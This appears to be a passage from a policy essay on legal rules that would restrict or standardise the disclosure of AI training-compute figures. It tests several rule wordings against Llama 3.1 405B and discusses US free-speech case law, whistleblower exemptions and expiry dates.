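| Use bands and delays | A developer may publish only the tenfold band its training compute falls in, and the exact total nine months after release. | The delays in the British cement order |
| Publish totals | A developer must report its training compute to the regulator, which publishes only industry totals. | The cement order's totals for three or more producers |
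| Add a standard figure | A developer that publishes any figure about the scale of training must print the official compute total beside it. | Regulation G, for company-defined profit |

A ban on publishing one named figure is the easiest rule to write, obey and enforce, because anyone can see whether a document states a FLOP total. It fails whenever readers can get the same number another way. A list of banned proxies is nearly as clear, since a developer's staff can check a draft against it, but it covers only the proxies that the regulator has thought of. Cigarette makers hardly used blue, gold or silver in product names before the United States banned words such as "light", so a list written then would probably have omitted those colours.

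### Four of the rules applied to Llama 3.1 405B

Applying these wordings to Meta's release of Llama 3.1 405B shows how differently they would work. In this test, the recovery limit is a factor of three, each band for the total spans a factor of ten, and readers guess missing inputs from the same ranges as before.

| Rule | Best inputs Meta could still publish | Reader's estimate in FLOP | Largest recovery error |
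|---|---|---|---|
| Bar the total | Parameters and tokens | 3.8e25 | 1.0 |
| Also bar parameters, tokens and chip-hours | Emissions, chip type and number format, plus hours and emissions for a smaller model | 3.3e25 to 4.9e25 | 1.3 |
| Also bar emissions and electricity | Number of chips, chip type and number format | 2.5e25 to 7.6e25 | 2.0 |
| Limit recovery to a factor of three | Parameters or tokens, but not both | 4.4e24 to 8.7e25 (from parameters) | 8.7 |
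| Bands for the total only | Parameters and tokens | 3.8e25 | 1.0 |
| Bands for the total and wide bands for every input | The band for the total | 1e25 to 1e26 | 3.8 |

A rule that barred only the total would have hidden nothing. Also barring parameters, tokens and chip-hours raises the error only to 1.3. If the rule covered only the largest model, a reader could still have calculated its chip-hours from its emissions and the smaller model's figures, all of which are in Microsoft's copy of the model card.

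If the rule also restricts emissions and electricity figures, the best remaining clue to the size of a training run is the number of chips. The rule would then remove figures that researchers need to study AI's energy use, and a rival could still tell whether Meta's next run was ten times larger.

Any rule that covers parameters would also have forced Meta to rename the model, since 405B is the parameter count. A new name wouldn't have hidden the count, because Meta released the parameters and anyone could download and count them. EU law encourages such releases. The European Commission (2025) explains in its guidelines for developers of general-purpose models that an open-source model qualifies for certain exemptions only if its parameters and information on its architecture are public. A regulator could hide the parameter counts of open models only by restricting the models' release, which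 is a far bigger step than restricting disclosure of a number.

The recovery limit hides the most in this test and still lets the developer choose what to publish. But other public information can make an otherwise permitted figure break the rule. The EU requires developers to publish a summary of their training data that gives the amount of text as one of three ranges, the highest of which is more than 10 trillion tokens. If a developer in the highest range trained on its text about once, a reader could combine that range with a parameter count of 405 billion to calculate a minimum of 2.4e25 FLOP, and the largest error would fall from 8.7 to 2.3. Publishing the parameter count would then break the rule.

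The clause also has to define how to measure the error in a reader's estimate. From the parameter count alone, estimates run from 4.4e24 to 8.7e25 FLOP. The geometric mean of that range is 2.0e25, which is off by less than a factor of two. If the rule measured error from this middle estimate alone, Meta couldn't have published the parameter count. Using the whole range makes more sense, because a reader who happens to guess well has no way of knowing it.

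Someone else may supply the missing number later. Suppose a developer publishes its parameter count in July and a supplier reveals the chip-hours in September. The developer should not be in breach for something it published lawfully, so a breach under the clause should depend only on what was public in July.

Lawyers would probably still call the recovery limit too vague, since no developer can know everything its readers know. A regulator could respond by publishing a calculator with fixed assumptions about chip speeds, utilisation and the length of training runs. A developer would enter every figure it planned to publish, plus those already public, and would be treated as complying if the resulting range was wide enough. Rivals who know more than the calculator assumes would make more accurate estimates, so the regulator should require a somewhat wider range than it needs.

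### Statements made for a purpose

A purpose test can cover substitutes that a list or a calculator would miss, such as a code name or a remark on an earnings call, while allowing numbers that a company publishes for other reasons. Nobody could apply it by looking only at Llama's figures, because the legality of the model card would depend on whether Meta listed emissions out of environmental concern or to convey the training total.

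Under a purpose test, the regulator would need drafts and emails to prove a breach, and careful companies would make sure those drafts gave an innocent reason. Accidental disclosures would also be lawful. The CMA treated Hanson's mistaken payment to its trade association as a breach, but a purpose test would have allowed it. Researchers might also publish less than the rule allows for fear of how an official would read their motives.

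A developer's purpose may be more useful for deciding the penalty. A regulator could use the recovery limit to decide whether a developer broke the rule, and raise the fine if it found that the developer had chosen the proxy deliberately.

### Bands and delays

Compute bands let the public learn a model's rough scale. They add little information if their edges are 1e25 and 1e26 FLOP, because these are the thresholds in the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, and outsiders can often tell which developers those laws cover.

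A band has to be much wider than ordinary rounding. Meta announced that it had trained its largest model on "over 15 trillion tokens". Even that rounded figure and the model's 405 billion parameters give an estimate of 3.6e25 FLOP, about 4% below the total that Meta published.

The EU already uses bands for AI figures, though in confidential documents. The *Model Documentation Form*, part of the voluntary code of practice for the AI Act, gives different readers different levels of detail:

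| Information | EU AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Parameters | Two significant figures | Range | Range |
| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing |
| Training time | Days and chip-days, to one significant figure | Range | Nothing |
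| Energy used in training | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Nothing |

An official at a national authority could often estimate the compute much more precisely than its order of magnitude. The form's example of a model name, "Llama 3.1-405B", includes the exact parameter count. If the developer rounded its training data to 20 trillion tokens, the official would know that the true number was between 15 and 25 trillion. Training on that data once would take between 3.6e25 and 6.1e25 FLOP.

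Energy gives an even better estimate. The chips for Llama 3.1 405B would have used about 22,000 megawatt-hours at full power. An official who also knew the chip type and number format could estimate the training compute at between 3.4e25 and 5.0e25 FLOP, which is off by a factor of at most 1.3. Such an estimate does little harm if only officials bound by confidentiality can make it, but a public version of the form would need wide bands in every row and model names that leave out parameter counts.

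A rule that uses bands also has to restrict comparisons between models, because a published ratio can narrow a band. Suppose one model falls in the band from 1e25 to 1e26 and its successor in the band from 1e26 to 1e27, and the developer announces that the new model used three times as much compute. The old model must then have used at least 3.3e25 and the new one at most 3e26, which narrows the new model's range from a factor of ten to a factor of three.

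Delaying publication gives the public the exact figure after most of its value to rivals is gone. *Training Compute Thresholds* puts the growth of training compute at four to five times a year. On that trend, a total published nine months late would understate the developer's newest run by roughly a factor of three. Rivals could correct for the trend, but their estimate would be off if the developer had departed from it, as Anthropic may have done in 2025.

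Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that controls on information about technical breakthroughs would be unlikely to work for long. He points out that DeepSeek reproduced the advance behind OpenAI's o1 model within a few months. Regulators would struggle to know which ideas to restrict, and a duty to register new ideas would burden research and invite abuse. He would accept information controls only in extremely narrow and dangerous domains.

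A training compute total goes out of date much sooner than an idea does. If rivals care about the total for nine months, the rule has to hold for only that long. But Caputo's point about leaks still applies, and a leak can end a restriction quickly even when the subject is very dangerous. In 1979 the US government won a court order that stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information.

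### Reports to the regulator and public totals

Requiring developers to report to a regulator lets officials keep information that a ban on disclosure withholds from the public. The EU has part of such a system in its *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), which commits developers that sign it to keep each version of their model documentation for ten years and give it to the AI Office on request. The code also encourages them to consider publishing some of it. The old versions would help a regulator that later suspected substitution, although they record what the developer knew rather than what it published.

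The sample clause adds regular reports and public totals, which the EU code does not include. The totals need the same protection as a statistical table. Suppose five developers report these amounts of training compute for half a year, in units of 1e26 FLOP: 5, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.3. The second-largest developer can subtract its own 2 from the total of 8.8 and conclude that the largest used at most 6.8, which is 36% above the actual 5. If *p* is set at 20, the regulator can publish the total because this error is larger than 20%.

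If the largest developer had used 20 instead of 5, the total would be 23.8. The second-largest could then estimate the largest developer's figure at 21.8, only 9% too high, so the regulator would have to withhold the total. A few companies do most of the largest training runs, so this could happen often, and the public might learn least when one developer is far ahead.

Independent researchers would lose the most from this arrangement, because they can't study how compute relates to capability or energy use from one total every six months. A regulator could let approved researchers work with the individual figures under a duty of confidentiality. The EU's Digital Services Act already gives vetted researchers a way to obtain data from very large online platforms. Such access would help established academics more than journalists or amateurs, who have found many of the proxies in use today.

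The regulator would also have to check the reports. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends asking for two estimates, one based on the hardware and one based on the parameters. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so the paper treats only an implausible gap, such as more than tenfold, as evidence of non-compliance. Regulators should therefore expect to catch large lies more easily than small ones.

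### A standard figure and how to count it

A rule that requires companies to disclose a standard figure, and bans none, leaves them no banned figure to replace. It suits a regulator that wants to protect customers and investors from misleading comparisons, but it can't help one that wants to keep the figure from rivals. Regulation G leaves out operating statistics, but an AI version should also cover related figures such as chip-hours and training costs, and claims such as "three times larger".

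A developer could avoid the requirement by publishing no figures about scale, as many already do. Readers might also gain little from the number. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways disclosure rules fail: the required information doesn't match the goal, nobody checks it, or it changes nothing. The paper cites earlier work that found most people neither understand mandatory disclosures nor find them useful. A total of 3.8e25 FLOP would mean nothing to most customers, so the rule would mainly help analysts, who could explain the comparison to others.

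A standard figure needs an official way of counting, and the European Commission's guidelines contain one. Developers must include in their cumulative total the compute used to generate any synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, even data they discard. If a model writes 100 answers and the developer trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The guidelines exclude from the count recomputation, the training of a teacher model for distillation, and research whose only benefit is what the staff learned. The Commission is therefore closer to the Frontier Model Forum than to Casper and colleagues on teacher models and recomputation.

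This method applies when a developer checks whether its model crosses the Act's threshold for systemic risk. For models without systemic risk, the same guidelines count only the compute that directly updates the parameters, so one model could have two official totals. *Training Compute Thresholds* had suggested a different standard, the harmonic mean of the hardware-based and parameter-based estimates. For Llama 3.1 405B at 40% utilisation, that gives 4.1e25 FLOP, about 7% more than Meta reported.

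A disclosure ban should cover every count of the operations used to develop the model, so that a developer can't switch to a count the ban omits. If the regulator instead requires a standard figure, the rule should allow exactly one count, because a broad definition would let each developer choose the most favorable one. In both cases, the law can leave the details to a technical standard that officials update, which Casper and colleagues recommend doing every three or six months.

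The Commission also accepts estimates that the developer believes are accurate to within 30%. For a reported total of 3.8e25 FLOP, that allows a true value from 2.7e25 to 4.9e25. An outsider who knew Meta's chip-hours would estimate between 3.3e25 and 4.9e25, which is about as accurate as the Commission asks the developer to be. A recovery limit below 1.3 would therefore protect precision that the official figure may not have.

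### Capability figures before release

If a rule barred a developer from publishing its model's score on a public benchmark, independent testers could run the benchmark themselves once they had access to the model and publish the result, perhaps within days. Such a rule would hide little about a released model except results from configurations that only the developer can use. It would matter mainly before release, so a clause might read: "Until it releases a model, a developer may not publish test results for it or any statement that lets readers rank it against released models."

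That wording would cover the index scores that Anthropic published for three unreleased models and the pretraining loss that OpenAI published for its latest internal model. The wording refers to rank because a recovery factor makes little sense for many capability figures. A model that scores 180 on an index isn't twice as capable as one that scores 90. Rank is also what a thief would most want to know. There is little need to bar figures as uncertain as METR's time horizons.

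Demonstrations are harder to restrict than scores. If an unreleased model proves an open mathematical conjecture, the published proof shows how strong the model is, even without a benchmark result. A regulator could require the developer not to name the model, but mathematicians would suspect a new one, and blocking publication would deprive them of the result. Exempting scientific results would be better, although it would still reveal some information about the model's capability.

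Test results for a released model may also reveal something about its training compute, even if a rule bars disclosure of that figure. *Training Compute Thresholds* suggests that regulators could estimate training compute from benchmark scores when they check developers' reports. Rivals could try the same method. Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4o and o3, which have nearly the same pretraining loss but very different scores, suggests that such estimates would often be poor.

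### Free speech in the United States

American courts would review any of these bans under the First Amendment. For commercial speech, such as advertising, they use a test from *Central Hudson* (1980), a case about a New York ban on advertising that promoted the use of electricity. The government may ban commercial speech that is misleading or concerns something unlawful. To restrict other commercial speech, it must have a substantial interest, and the restriction must directly advance that interest and go no further than necessary. The Supreme Court accepted that saving energy was a substantial interest but struck down the ban because it also stopped advertising for efficient appliances.

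A ban on compute figures could fail this test by being too narrow or too broad. If it barred only the FLOP total, a developer could show the court that the ban achieves nothing, because readers can still estimate the total by multiplying parameters by tokens. If it also barred parameters, emissions and chip counts, the developer could argue that it goes much further than necessary.

In *Rubin v. Coors Brewing* (1995), the US Supreme Court struck down a 1935 federal ban on printing alcohol content on beer labels. The government feared that brewers would otherwise compete to make stronger beer. The Court accepted the government's aim but found too many gaps in the law, including that brewers could still signal a strong beer by calling it "malt liquor". A company can therefore use evidence of substitution to help defeat a rule that it has been getting around.

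A court could also strike down a rule that allows disclosure to some readers but not others. Unless the doctor agreed, a Vermont law barred pharmacies from selling records of a doctor's prescriptions for use in drug marketing and barred drug companies from using the records to market drugs. Researchers could still get the records. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down the law because it singled out marketing and the companies that do it. A rule that let developers give compute figures to academics but not use them to impress investors would look similar. So would the purpose test if it prohibited using the figures for promotion.

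Scientific papers generally receive more protection than advertising, so a ban covering them would face an even stricter test. The government might argue that national security justifies the ban, but it would need evidence of harm from the particular figure, and there is no recorded case of a published compute total causing such harm. Requiring a short delay, or a wide range in place of the exact figure, would be easier to defend than a permanent ban because it restricts less speech.

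The requirement to add a standard figure is the safest of the seven. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Court let Ohio require lawyers who advertised "no win, no fee" cases to mention that clients might still owe court costs. Governments have more freedom to require factual, uncontroversial information that corrects a misleading impression than to suppress true information. A developer might still argue that the official way of counting compute is controversial, which is another reason to set the counting method through a technical standard.

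### Duties to publish, and publication abroad

A ban can also conflict with laws that require disclosure. Under US federal securities law, a company can be liable for leaving out a fact that a reasonable investor would consider important if the omission makes its other statements misleading. Suppose a developer has told investors that its next model will be its largest yet, and a chip shortage then halves the planned compute. The developer may have to correct its earlier statement. A state regulator couldn't override that federal duty, though Congress could.

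The cement order lets producers give their volumes to anyone the law requires them to inform. An AI rule could make the same exception but require the least precise statement that satisfies the disclosure law. In the example, investors need to know that the model will be smaller than promised, and the developer can tell them that without giving a FLOP total.

Bands would also fit existing AI transparency laws better than a complete ban. Shen and colleagues describe California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, including its size. Developers can give the number of data points as a general range, as they can in the EU's public summary. A federal ban on all statements about token counts would conflict with both requirements, but a rule that allowed wide ranges could leave them in place.

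A developer could also move its announcements to another country, so a rule should cover its subsidiaries and partners wherever they publish. Casper and colleagues suggest a useful definition, which treats several legal entities in a formal partnership as a single developer. The regulator would still have little power over a foreign developer with no domestic business. Such a developer could publish large compute totals and appear to be ahead while its competitors had to stay silent, so domestic companies would press for the rule's repeal.

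### Exemptions and an end date

The most valuable statements about unreleased models are often warnings. When OpenAI announced that Astra might meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, it showed thieves which model to steal but also let defenders know what to prepare for. A rule should allow such warnings, and the exemption could read: "A developer may publish a restricted figure if people need it to understand an incident or a danger." Without the condition that people need the figure, a developer could call any announcement a safety report and include its compute total in it.

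If a warning would help thieves more than defenders, the developer could tell the regulator and the organisations at risk first, and the public once protections were in place. Security researchers often handle software flaws in a similar way, telling the maker privately and publishing after a fixed period, commonly 90 days. Without a fixed period, a company could postpone an embarrassing safety finding indefinitely.

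Outside evaluators need the same freedom as developers. Otherwise, a company could use the rule to silence an evaluator who finds that its model is dangerous. The exemption should therefore cover safety findings no matter who makes them, and should cancel any contract that forbids an evaluator from reporting a danger to the regulator.

Employees should be able to give any restricted figure to the regulator, a lawyer or the legislature without punishment. The EU already has part of this protection. *Training Compute Thresholds* notes that the AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive also protects some public disclosures, for example when the authorities have failed to act on a report or the danger is imminent. An American rule would need its own version, because otherwise it would be a breach to leak a compute figure to show that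 a company had lied to its regulator.

The rule should also expire. The European Commission has promised to review its guidelines when experience or new technology makes it necessary, but it has set no date. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, partly because companies can time their plans around fixed reviews. Continuous assessment is a good way to update a list of proxies or the assumptions in a calculator, but it is a weaker safeguard than expiry for a restriction on speech, because officials can leave the restriction in place by doing nothing.

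The rule would expire after two years unless the regulator renewed it. Before renewing it, the regulator would have to publish the results of its recovery tests. If analysts using only suppliers' announcements, satellite pictures and other outside sources could already estimate the restricted figures to within the accuracy limit, the rule would lapse.
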